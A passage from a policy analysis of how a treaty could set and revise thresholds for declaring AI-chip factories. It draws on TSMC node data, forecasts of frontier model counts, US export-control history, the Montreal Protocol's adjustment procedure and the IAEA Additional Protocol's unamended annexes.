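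TSMC's accounts show a smaller benefit. In the third quarter of 2025, with the frontier at 3 nm, a lag of two nodes would have covered 7 nm or better, which was 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue. A year later it would have covered 5 nm or better, or 69%, whereas a threshold fixed at 7 nm would have covered 79%. But because TSMC's total revenue grew over that year, covered revenue would have risen by about 32% even under the peg, compared with about 51% under the fixed threshold.

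The most detailed forecast of how fixed and pegged thresholds behave concerns AI models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would cross thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They assumed that the world's AI computing would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

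"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, up from 23 at the end of 2024, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. The EU's AI Act uses that threshold. For 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a US rule that the government has since dropped, the median is 81. A threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028.

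The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the fixed-threshold figures are cumulative and the pegged ones are not. The differences between successive medians suggest about 22 new models above 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The number of models newly covered each year therefore roughly doubles over that period under the fixed threshold, while it stays flat under the peg.

Much of that flatness also comes from Kumar and Manning's assumptions. They keep each size class's share of training compute roughly constant relative to the largest model, and they draw the largest model's share from the same range every year. The number of models close to the largest in size therefore cannot change much, however fast total computing grows. The number varied more in the data they used to check the method, where 7 models were within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, followed by 19, 16 and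 11 in the following years.

The forecast applies to factories only in a general way. As an industry grows, a fixed threshold covers more each year, and a moving threshold covers less than a fixed one would. But a developer trains a model once, so it counts only in that year, while a factory keeps producing and has to be counted every year. Fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge chips, so the building plans of two or three companies can change the total more than any long-run trend.

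### Factories that drop off the list

A plant's output of AI chips does not fall when it drops off the list. Under a frontier peg, the start of 5 nm production at TSMC in the spring of 2020 would have ended declarations from 16/14 nm plants. That quarter, OpenAI published GPT-3, then the most capable language model, which it had trained on Nvidia V100 processors made in such plants, using a variant of TSMC's 16 nm process.

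Better algorithms make the loss more serious. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a chip from TSMC's first 7 nm plant would contribute about 3,800 times as much towards that level when the plant left the list as when it joined seven and a half years earlier.

The peg's effects would differ most between leading and trailing states. John Moolenaar, who chairs a US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, has said that China cannot make chips finer than 7 nm at scale and is at least seven years behind, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site. If he is right, a lag of two nodes would now exempt essentially all of China's volume production of AI chips, including the 480,000 H100-equivalents Huawei plans for 2026. Taiwan would have to declare most of TSMC's business.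 American controls on chipmaking equipment would make this imbalance worse, because holding Chinese factories at 7 nm would also keep them exempt.

A government that mainly fears a rival pulling ahead might still accept a threshold pegged to the frontier node. Kumar and Manning similarly base the choice between relative and absolute thresholds for AI models on whether the risk comes from being near the frontier or from the amount of computing itself.

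### The American rule of two generations

The main precedent comes from export control. GAO found that the United States had followed an unwritten practice of keeping Chinese chipmaking at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art. The under secretary for export administration described the practice to the auditors in March 2001 and confirmed it in January 2002, after leaving office. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all denied that it was policy. But Commerce wrote in its comments on the draft report that officials limited certain exports to two generations behind the state of the art, and that they had approved better equipment for American companies' subsidiaries in China.

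Meanwhile the gap between American and Chinese chipmaking had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. Other countries sold China equipment that the United States would not. In 1998 American officials denied Emcore, a New Jersey company, a licence to supply a machine to a research institute in Hebei, and the institute bought an equivalent one from Germany. The United States itself denied only 0.4% of equipment licences by value from 1997 to 2000, and in five years it had made no checks in China on how buyers used chipmaking equipment.

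The closing gap is weaker evidence against a declaration threshold than against an export rule. An export rule meant to hold a rival back has failed when the rival catches up, whereas a declaration rule would have added China's best plants to the list as they came within two generations of the frontier.

The trouble officials had with definitions and measurement carries over better. Since 1987, the government had not completed a study of what equipment foreign suppliers could offer. The Defense Department disputed GAO's finding that China was one generation behind, citing a press release from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. American agencies could not agree on how far behind China was, so rival governments would struggle too unless the treaty said exactly what to measure.

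The same report shows that a relative gap can be a poor guide to military use. The F-22 fighter, then still in testing, relied on a processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what China could already make. Keeping China two generations behind the frontier would not have denied it such chips.

By July 2008 China's most advanced chipmaker was producing at 65 nm and American companies at 45 nm, a gap that GAO counted as one generation, or one to two years. The gap had stopped closing, though China still bought about 97% of its chipmaking equipment, by value, from abroad. American policy had also begun to depend more on the buyer. From 2007, officials could let Chinese companies they trusted receive some equipment without individual licences.

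The White House publicly abandoned the relative standard on 16 September 2022. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this part of the speech the administration's most explicit statement of the shift so far. The fixed limits of October 2022 followed three weeks later. A fixed limit suits that aim because the permitted technology stays the same as the frontier advances.

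### Older chips for China in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration returned to relative reasoning for finished chips. In July 2025, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would sell China roughly its "fourth best" chip and stay one step ahead of what China could build (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). In December, President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 but excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, the newspaper Eastern Mirror reported. Officials justified the decision partly by saying the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest products. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, defended the decision on similar grounds, noting that the H200's design dates from 2022.

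Chris McGuire disagreed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, arguing that the decision effectively ended the policy of keeping the largest possible lead. The H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China, and better than anything Huawei planned to make for at least two years. He also pointed out that a buyer can combine many older chips into a data centre that can train the most advanced models.

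The written rule is less relative than the speeches. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets fixed limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, which do not change when Nvidia releases a new generation of chips. It applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when it was published. One condition is relative, but it limits the quantity shipped. A company's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed 50% of its shipments of that chip to American users. In a press release, the bureau quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that export controls should evolve with technology, but the rule leaves any such changes to future decisions by officials.

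The United States returned to a relative standard in its reasoning but did not adopt an automatic peg. The quantities approved for sale support McGuire's point about older chips. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 officials had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Even if each counts as only one H100-equivalent, the approved chips amount to nearly twice Huawei's planned output for the year.

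Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the third quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them despite US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In November the Commerce Department also issued new restrictions, which *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes as aimed at third-party data centres abroad. Treasury secretary Bessent said that older chips needed no further limits.

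"One generation behind" also means something different for a chip than for a factory. The H200 and Blackwell are different generations of Nvidia processor, but both belong to TSMC's 5 nm generation. A factory threshold cannot separate them, whatever lag the parties choose.

### Repairing the peg

A separate peg for each state would end the trailing state's exemption. The formula becomes g ≥ Fₛ(t) − L, where Fₛ(t) is the most advanced generation in volume production in state s. If China's is 7 nm, a lag of two generations means it would have to declare factories at 16/14 nm or better, while Taiwan's threshold stays at 5 nm. But a state whose best factory is at 28 nm would have to declare it and perhaps much older ones, even if none of them had ever made an AI chip.

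Moolenaar has proposed a similar idea for exports. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) quotes his July 2025 call for a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above current Chinese capability. In an August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he suggested basing it on a yearly intelligence assessment of the best chip that China could make at commercial scale. The test would measure processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. A government can base its export rules on its own intelligence, but a treaty partner would hardly accept a rival's secret estimate as the basis for its legal duties. Each state would also have a reason to hide its best process, since admitting to a trailing edge of 5 nm rather than 7 nm would change the list.

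Another repair drops the node and uses a share of world AI computing output. A plant is declarable if

its yearly output ÷ the world's yearly output ≥ x

With x at 1%, at most 100 plants can be declarable, which caps the burden but not the undeclared amount. If the world made 20 million H100-equivalents in a year, a plant could make almost 200,000 without declaring them. After world output had doubled twice, it could make almost 800,000. A plant with a steady output of 480,000 would therefore be declarable at first but not later, just as it would under a node peg. The rule would also be circular, like any threshold based on output, and an owner could split production between sites to stay below 1%.

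The August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP proposes holding China's total AI computing power, including imported chips, to 10% of America's. Because this cap applies to the whole country, it at least removes the incentive to split plants. A December letter from the committee (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, so the cap would be about 7.5% of the world total. This cap, too, would grow in absolute terms whenever American capacity grew.

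An absolute floor is the simplest repair. The parties choose a generation A that always stays declarable, and the rule becomes

g ≥ the smaller of F(t) − L and A

With the floor at 7 nm (A = 3) and a lag of two, the threshold would have moved from 10 nm to 7 nm in December 2022 and stayed there when 2 nm production began. From then on, the peg no longer moves the threshold, so the parties have the same over-capture as with a fixed threshold at 7 nm.

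The floor works better if it applies only to plants that make AI chips. An ordinary 7 nm plant could then leave the list when the frontier moved, while a 7 nm plant whose dies go into packages with HBM would stay on it. The parties could tighten this floor by a fixed step each year to account for better algorithms. But a plant that had left the list could later accept an order for AI chips, so its owner would have to report the order before production started. The other parties would also need a way to check plants no longer on the list.

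## Pre-agreed schedules and one-way changes

Negotiators can also settle future changes when they sign the agreement. With a schedule, they write the steps and dates into the agreement, and the threshold then changes without a vote. Nobody has to establish where the frontier is, as they would if the threshold were pegged to the frontier node. With a ratchet, negotiators leave the dates open but make it easier to move the threshold in one direction than the other. For example, a majority could tighten the threshold, but relaxing it would require every party's consent.

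The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has both a schedule and a procedure for changing that schedule without ratification. It is the best-documented case of states agreeing in advance that their commitments could change in response to new evidence.

### How wrong a schedule can be

A relaxing schedule might require factories at 16/14 nm or better to be declared until the end of 2029, then only those at 7 nm or better until the end of 2033. A tightening schedule would start at 7 nm and add older plants as algorithms improve. Either gives companies dates they can plan around, which no chipmaker can shift by announcing a node early. But either schedule could set poor thresholds if the forecast behind it is wrong.

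The error is easy to work out for a threshold on transistor density. Suppose negotiators expect density to double every *a* years and write a limit that doubles at that pace, but density really doubles every *b* years. After *t* years the limit is wrong by a factor of

2^(t/a) ÷ 2^(t/b) = 2^(t/a − t/b)

If the limit doubles every two years (a = 2) and the frontier's density every three (b = 3), then after six years (t = 6) the limit has grown eightfold and density only fourfold, so the limit is too high by a factor of two. If it began at a quarter of the frontier's density, it is now at half. After twelve years it equals the frontier's density, and soon afterwards no factory is declarable. If a and b are swapped, the limit falls to an eighth of the frontier's density after six years, and many ordinary plants become declarable.

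Small mistakes matter much less. If the negotiators had assumed 2.5 years instead of 2, the limit would have taken fifteen years to be off by a factor of two.

Growth in chip density has slowed considerably. Nvidia publishes transistor counts and die areas for its AI processors, and dividing the first by the second gives the density of the finished chip.

| Chip | Announced | Transistors | Die area | Density per mm² |
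|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | May 2017 | 21.1 billion | 815 mm² | 26 million |
| A100 | May 2020 | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 66 million |
| H100 | March 2022 | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 million |

Density doubled about every 2.2 years between the first two chips and every 3.1 years between the last two. TSMC's figures for each node show the same slowdown. The company advertised 1.8 times the logic density for 5 nm over 7 nm, 1.6 to 1.7 times for 3 nm over 5 nm, and at least 1.15 times for 2 nm over 3 nm. The last figure exaggerates the drop because it is for a whole chip, including memory and analogue circuits, which shrink less than logic. Published estimates suggest that density grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 in the five and a half years between TSMC's 5 nm and 2 nm processes, a rate of one doubling every 4.7 to 6.3 years.

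Negotiators writing a schedule in the spring of 2020 would have seen transistor density doubling about every 2.5 years, based on the step from 7 nm to 5 nm. If they had set the limit at a quarter of the density of 5 nm and let it double at that rate, 5 nm plants would have left the list in the spring of 2025, when they were making Nvidia's Blackwell processors. If the limit had instead risen as fast as density actually did, those plants would have stayed on the list until at least late 2029.

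Forecasts of algorithmic progress can go wrong faster because the progress is faster. If a schedule halves a computing limit each year, but the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the limit will be about eleven times (1.5⁶) too loose after six years. The parties should not expect to know the rate of algorithmic progress to within a factor of 1.5 when they sign.

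### Who would want a ratchet

A ratchet needs no forecast of the pace, only a view about which mistake is worse.

People who worry about AI progress on older chips would want a threshold that can only be tightened. They expect better algorithms and packaging to make today's ordinary plants useful for AI, and they don't want one reluctant state to keep those plants off the list. They can also point out that once the parties relax the threshold, the plants that fall below it stop reporting, so the parties lose the data they would need to tell whether they had relaxed it too far.

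Chipmakers and states with a lot of ordinary production would prefer a relax-only rule. A company that accepts reporting for its newest plant has reason to fear that a majority of foreign governments will later extend reporting, and perhaps inspections, to its older plants. Under a relax-only rule, the agreement can never become more burdensome than it was at signing, which also makes it easier for parliaments to approve.

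Which side a state would take on tightening the threshold depends more on how much of its production lies just beyond the current one than on the size of its chip industry. A 7 nm threshold already covers about 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue, so tightening it to 28 nm would add at most the remaining 21%. China has been building a lot of capacity at 28 nm and older nodes, so the same change could increase the number of plants it declares from a handful to dozens.

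Both ratchets make mistakes hard to undo. The US limits on memory chips of December 2024 left out factories that officials had meant to include, and a correction six weeks later tightened them. Under a relax-only ratchet, any state with one of those factories could have blocked that correction.

A tighten-only ratchet may also produce less tightening than a rule that works both ways, because states hesitate to take a step they cannot reverse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that 28 nm plants will matter for AI over the next ten years. It values adding them to the list of covered plants at +1 a year if they matter and −2 a year if they don't. If the listing is permanent, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the government votes against it. If the parties could remove the plants after two years, once it was clear whether they mattered, the expected value would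 be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, and the government would vote in favour.

### The ozone treaty's two procedures

The Montreal Protocol came into force in January 1989 with a schedule for CFCs, which companies used in fridges and spray cans, and for halons, which put out fires. In its 1987 wording, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* required a freeze on CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cuts to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The last cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise, so states that opposed it had to win a vote to stop it.

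When the Montreal Protocol was signed, it was uncertain whether compounds of chlorine and bromine were destroying ozone. Data released soon afterward confirmed that they were, according to Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*. The drafters had allowed for new evidence. Article 6, as quoted in an early report by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, requires the parties to assess the controls beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. The first four panels covered science, environmental effects, technology and economics, according to the secretariat's web page *Assessment Panels*.

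On the basis of an assessment, the parties can make an "adjustment", which changes the amount or timing of the cuts for a chemical already on the treaty's lists. Under the current wording of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties try for consensus and, if that fails, can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those present and voting, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision doesn't need ratification by any parliament, binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

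The double majority dates from 1990. The original text required two-thirds of the votes and at least half of total consumption, which gave the big industrial users a great deal of power. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), the amendment agreed in London, replaced the consumption test with the two country groups. It also created a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance.

Adding a new chemical takes an "amendment", which is much closer to an ordinary treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 9* lets two-thirds of the parties adopt an amendment, but it binds only the states that ratify it. The parties found this slow from the start. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/16* records that they asked at the London meeting for a review of how to speed up the procedure.

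The Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* shows how much ratification can delay treaty changes. Adjustments agreed in 1990, 1992 and 1997 each took effect the following year, and the amendments from the same meetings took effect only a year later. But the adjustments then bound every party, whereas it took until 2014 for every party to ratify the first four amendments, 15 to 24 years after their adoption. In 2016, parties agreed a fifth amendment in Kigali to cover HFCs, which replaced ozone-destroying chemicals but warm the climate. In October 2026, 23 of the 198 parties had still not ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

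### Faster at almost every meeting

The adjustments of the early 1990s greatly changed the CFC schedule. The table compares the 1987 limits for developed countries with those in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990), from London, and its *Annex I* (1992), from Copenhagen. The figures are percentages of 1986 consumption.

| In force in January | 1987 text | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
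| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a developed country could have used a total of 4.85 times its 1986 CFC consumption from 1994 through 2000. The parties cut that to 2.45 times in London in 1990 and to 0.5 times, apart from small exemptions, in Copenhagen in 1992. In London they also dropped the first cut, of 20%, due in 1993, in exchange for much deeper cuts later, and agreed to meet again in 1992 with the aim of speeding up the schedule. In Copenhagen they also moved the end date for halons from 2000 to 1994.

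At later meetings, the parties tightened limits on other chemicals. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, in 1995 they lowered the cap on HCFCs, the transitional replacements for CFCs, by cutting one component from 3.1% to 2.8% of a country's 1989 CFC consumption. They also agreed that year to phase out the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries by 2010, and in 1997 they moved the date up to 2005. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007) requires developing countries to stop using HCFCs by 2030, ten years earlier than previously agreed, except for a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

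The parties have also loosened a limit. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*, in 2018, countries may use their small remaining HCFC allowance for fire-protection equipment, rocket engines and the treatment of burns as well as for cooling equipment. The parties made this change because their technical panel had reported a continuing need, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*. The adjustment procedure legally allows the same majority to move a limit in either direction, but it has worked like a ratchet because almost all the parties wanted tighter limits. The treaty's only true one-way rule is that each country may always adopt stricter controls than the treaty requires.

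The parties have also adopted every adjustment by consensus, without ever using their majority vote. The possibility of a vote may have made holdouts more willing to settle, but the record doesn't show how a large state would behave after losing one.

### What carries over to chips

By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported. Most of that progress had causes other than the adjustment procedure. The parties agreed on a goal of zero and argued mainly about the date. Substitutes were available for many uses, and some of the companies that made CFCs also stood to sell the replacements. The fund agreed in London helped poorer countries with the cost, and trade bans made it expensive to stay outside the treaty.

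A chip threshold has no such end point, because better algorithms are a reason to tighten it and the spread of ordinary products onto newer nodes is a reason to loosen it. Even if an expert panel measured both trends, the parties could still disagree about which way to move the threshold, because that depends on how much over-capture each state will accept. Substitutes matter less here, at least if the agreement only requires declarations, since a chipmaker can declare a plant and keep running it.

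The Montreal Protocol is also a limited precedent for updating thresholds quickly. Its parties can decide by majority how much of a listed chemical a country may use, but changing which chemicals are listed requires ratification. Moving a production threshold changes which factories are covered, so under the Montreal model it would require ratification too. States might be more willing to let a majority extend a reporting duty than a ban, though probably not if the duty came with inspections.

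The double majority would also work differently in an AI agreement. The Montreal Protocol has nearly 200 parties in two large groups, so no single country can block an adjustment. Perhaps a dozen states make chips that an AI agreement would cover. If negotiators divided them into leading and trailing producers, and the trailing group had three members, any two could block a change. China would have a veto if it were the only member of that group. The protocol's 1987 text weighted votes by consumption. Weighting them by chip output would give most of the power to Taiwan, if the other parties allowed it to sign.

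American law also complicates updates. The D.C. Circuit (2006), a US federal appeals court, noted that Congress had included future adjustments in its definition of the ozone treaty, so those adjustments needed no new ratification. But the court refused to enforce another kind of decision by the parties, on exempt uses of methyl bromide, partly because it doubted that Congress had meant to let an international body make law. For an AI agreement's updates to bind American chipmakers, Congress would need to pass similar wording.

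Negotiators could let a Montreal-style majority move the threshold in either direction between 5 nm and 28 nm, and require an amendment to go beyond that range. When it signed, each state would know how far its duties could grow, which is most of what supporters of a relax-only ratchet want. Those worried about older chips could still add 16/14 nm plants without unanimity. A state with many plants at 28 nm would assume from the start that it might have to declare them, and would want something in return.

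## Periodic review by a technical body

Under the Montreal Protocol, panels of experts report on the science and technology before the parties change a limit. An AI agreement could similarly have a standing technical body that studies the chip industry every year or two and recommends whether to tighten, relax or keep the production threshold. Such a body can respond to developments that no formula or schedule covers, such as a packaging method that makes 28 nm dies more useful for AI, or the car industry's move to 7 nm chips. However, this approach requires someone to collect the data and states to act on the advice.

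### A review from start to finish

For each process node, the body would need to know how many wafers the world's plants can process, what share of them carry AI chips, and how much total computing power those chips provide. The plants' owners would have to supply most of this information through their governments.

However, owners of factories outside the threshold declare nothing. A body that relied on declarations would learn much about over-capture but little about under-capture. It could learn more about under-capture from companies further down the supply chain. Suppose packaging firms report using 2.4 million AI logic dies in a year, while declared factories report shipping 2.1 million. Unless the packaging firms drew on old stock, the other 300,000 dies came from undeclared factories.

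The IAEA already does something similar with nuclear trade. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) describes how the agency's analysts compare the exports one state reports with the imports another reports, and both with public trade data. A mismatch gives the agency grounds to ask for an explanation and sometimes to visit. For chips, this method would miss any AI processor that works without HBM or advanced packaging. It would also fail against a state that controlled its whole supply chain and misreported every stage consistently.

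Once it has the data, the body needs a test to apply. In February 2000, GAO reported that it could not assess the July 1999 relaxation of US computer controls. Officials had argued that the computers were so "widely available" that they had become "uncontrollable", but no law or regulation defined either term.

A treaty could instead set numerical triggers for the body's recommendations. The body might have to recommend tightening if undeclared plants make more than 5% of the world's new AI computing power, and relaxing if the plants at some node have made less than 0.5% for three years running. But if the world added 20 million H100-equivalents in a year, 5% would be a million, enough for 62,500 clusters of the size that Scher and colleagues want to monitor. Experts can measure the share, but whether a million undeclared H100-equivalents are tolerable is a political question that states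 would do better to settle when they sign the treaty than to leave to the experts.

Reviews also take time. Suppose the body has complete data for 2027 by March 2028 and makes its recommendation in September. The parties agree in December, and the new threshold takes effect in April 2029. By then, the production it is based on took place 21 months earlier, on average. If computing needs fall threefold each year, they fall about sevenfold over that period (3^1.75 ≈ 6.8). The body would therefore have to recommend a threshold for the industry it expects in two years rather than the one it has just measured, though this is still a much shorter forecast than a ten-year schedule needs.

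The final step is to accept or reject the recommendation. States can easily agree to a body that only advises, but they can also ignore it. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, an Experts Group works out changes that governments then adopt by consensus. A body that makes its own decisions can act faster, but few governments would let foreign officials extend their reporting duties without some way to block the change. One compromise is to let a recommendation take effect unless enough states object by a deadline.

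### The procedure in the draft treaty

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body, through its Director-General, proposes changes to technical definitions and monitoring rules. Each member of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto its decisions. The council also appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them.

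This ordinary procedure covers the definitions needed to monitor chip production, so the technical body could propose replacing the 28 nm definition of an advanced chip. The draft is less clear about how a proposal would be adopted. Its commentary describes quick decisions by the technical body, subject to veto, which suggests that a proposal takes effect unless a member objects. But the council's own "proactive" decisions require consensus. If one government never replied to a proposal, the threshold would change only if silence counted as consent. Negotiators would need to settle whether it does, because ignoring a proposal is much easier for a government than openly vetoing it.

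The Director-General can make emergency changes to training thresholds, cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. The text does not list the 28 nm chip definition, or anything else about chip production, among the things the Director-General can change in this way.

This omission probably matters little. A developer can start a training run in an afternoon, but a factory takes years to build and about three months to process an advanced wafer. A thirty-day change to a production threshold could expire before a plant newly subject to declaration finished its first batch.

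The lack of a regular production review is a bigger gap. The draft lets the technical body test new AI models to find out whether the limits on training, clusters, chip use and research need revising, but it leaves production monitoring off that list. A production review would need to consider both how much AI developers can do with a given amount of computing, which these tests would show, and what older factories could make. The technical body's division for chip tracking and manufacturing could study the factories, but the draft sets no deadline for doing so.

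The technical body may be able to act without changing the definition, because the draft does not specify who determines that a factory is "potentially producing" AI chips. If the technical body does, it could add individual plants as evidence came in, provided they were at 28 nm or better and neither council member objected. That would reduce the need to change the threshold, but it would give companies less of the predictability they want.

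### Nuclear annexes that nobody has amended

The closest parallel to a list of declarable chip factories is in the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their ordinary nuclear inspection arrangements. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997, after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Each year, a state with a protocol must declare the scale of operations at each location that carries out any of the fifteen activities in Annex I. Nearly all are types of manufacturing, such as making rotor tubes for enrichment centrifuges, zirconium tubes or nuclear-grade graphite. Annex II lists equipment and materials whose export the state must report each quarter.

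Negotiators expected both lists to go out of date. In 1996 some states wanted the agency's full General Conference, or even every state, to approve changes, while others feared this would take too long. They settled on a Belgian proposal that lets the Board amend either annex on the advice of a working group of experts, which any member state may join. The amendment takes effect four months later. *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) explains that it then applies automatically to every protocol in force. On paper, this rule is more powerful than the Montreal Protocol's, since new items need no ratification.

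The Board has never used it. Goodman and Stern found that up to 2023 no one had formally proposed amending either annex. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Panel Discussion*, record a single attempt to start the process. In 2006 the IAEA's staff suggested to a committee on strengthening inspections that the Board set up the working group, but the committee could not agree on any recommendations. The annexes appear not to have changed since 2023 either.

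Meanwhile, the technology advanced. Annex II came from a list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls. By 2019 the group was on the fourteenth revision of its list. Sevini and colleagues count ten additions to the list that are missing from Annex II, four of them from 1997, the year the Board approved the protocol.

Mayhew notes that Annex II leaves out electrorefiners, which some newer methods of reprocessing spent fuel use. It still includes nuclear-grade graphite, which has become so much easier to obtain that reports on it may no longer help inspectors. The entry on reactor coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, so companies may report pumps they needn't and omit others they should declare. Mayhew's centre in Vienna examined 38 technologies missing from the annexes and published case studies of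 12.

It is hard to tell how much harm this has done. The IAEA still relies on the declarations, and none of these papers identifies a secret programme that an updated list would have exposed. Nuclear engineering also changes slowly, whereas chipmakers have recently moved to a new generation about every two and three-quarter years. At that pace, they would go through nine generations in the 26 years from 1997 to 2023, and a list of chip factories left unchanged for that long would be useless.

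The Nuclear Suppliers Group also works by consensus and has revised its list regularly, so a consensus requirement can't fully explain the failure. The group's members are mostly states with nuclear industries to regulate, and the list is a regular item at their annual meetings. Under the Additional Protocol, someone must first propose an amendment, and the Board must then create a working group for it. Sevini and colleagues note that member states and the agency's staff would each prefer the other to make the proposal. Some states may also fear that a new annex would force them to change their own legal instruments, even though the amendment itself needs no ratification.

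Mayhew warns that the longer a procedure goes unused, the more political it becomes to invoke it. The IAEA's history supports this. In 1994 and 1996, its Board updated the list for a voluntary reporting scheme that preceded the protocol. Those changes were routine, partly because no state had to take part. After 26 years without an amendment, states would ask why a proposal to add a few valves and pumps was being made now and whom it was aimed at.

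The working group's experts would also have limited independence, because each interested government would send its own. During the negotiations, states rejected a proposal to let the agency's staff choose the members. The group would normally decide by consensus, so a single government could delay its advice before it reached a Board vote, though the group might be able to report several options instead of one recommendation. The Board could still reject the advice it received.

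An agreement on chips could avoid some of these problems by setting review dates in the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol does, and by giving the reviews to a permanent staff. No state would then have to ask for a review, and a recommendation to change nothing would be an ordinary result. Sevini and colleagues suggest starting with informal talks among the states that have the technology and using the formal procedure only near the end. For chips, those talks would involve only a handful of governments, and the other parties might well resent being left out.

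The negotiations of 1996 and 1997 also show the danger of postponing disputes. States could not agree whether to list plants that recover tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. The chair proposed adopting the items everyone agreed on and pointed out that the Board could add others later. Tritium is still not on the list. Similarly, if the parties to Scher and colleagues' draft signed it before agreeing on its unwritten annex, they might never have one.

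### Seven revisions in eight years

American controls on computer exports had the opposite problem, because the government could change them very easily. From 1993 the United States required a licence to send computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. By January 2002 the president had revised the threshold seven times, and GAO calculated in August 2002 that it had risen nearly a thousandfold.

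On average, the threshold doubled about every ten months. Over roughly the same period, from June 1993 to November 2001, the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer rose by a factor of about 120, according to the Top500 ranking. The reviews therefore relaxed the threshold much faster than the top supercomputers improved. Some of this may have corrected a threshold that was too tight to begin with, but it also suggests that the people asking for changes mostly wanted the threshold loosened.

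The last of the seven revisions moved the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. In August 2001, an alliance of American computer companies had asked for a change. By law, the president had to report to Congress on whether foreign suppliers offered comparable computers, what military uses such machines could have, and how those uses would affect national security. The report, dated 28 December 2001, relied mainly on a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. These servers come close to 190,000 MTOPS, and the report named ten companies as their makers.

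This prediction came from company representatives, who told defence officials that such servers would flood the market and that foreign competitors would win the sales if the threshold did not change. The Commerce Department looked at the manufacturers' websites but did not formally study foreign supply. Its officials explained that the industry had already made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such studies.

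GAO contacted the ten companies and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was making a 32-processor Itanium server. Some of the others planned to follow in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one because they saw little demand and there was not enough software. A market research firm found that no such servers had shipped in the first quarter of 2002. Unisys's director of government affairs also co-chaired the alliance that had asked for the change.

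The old threshold was not much of a burden either. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for sales to China. A company that wants a threshold relaxed will naturally describe the sales it might lose, but the government already had the number of applications in its own records.

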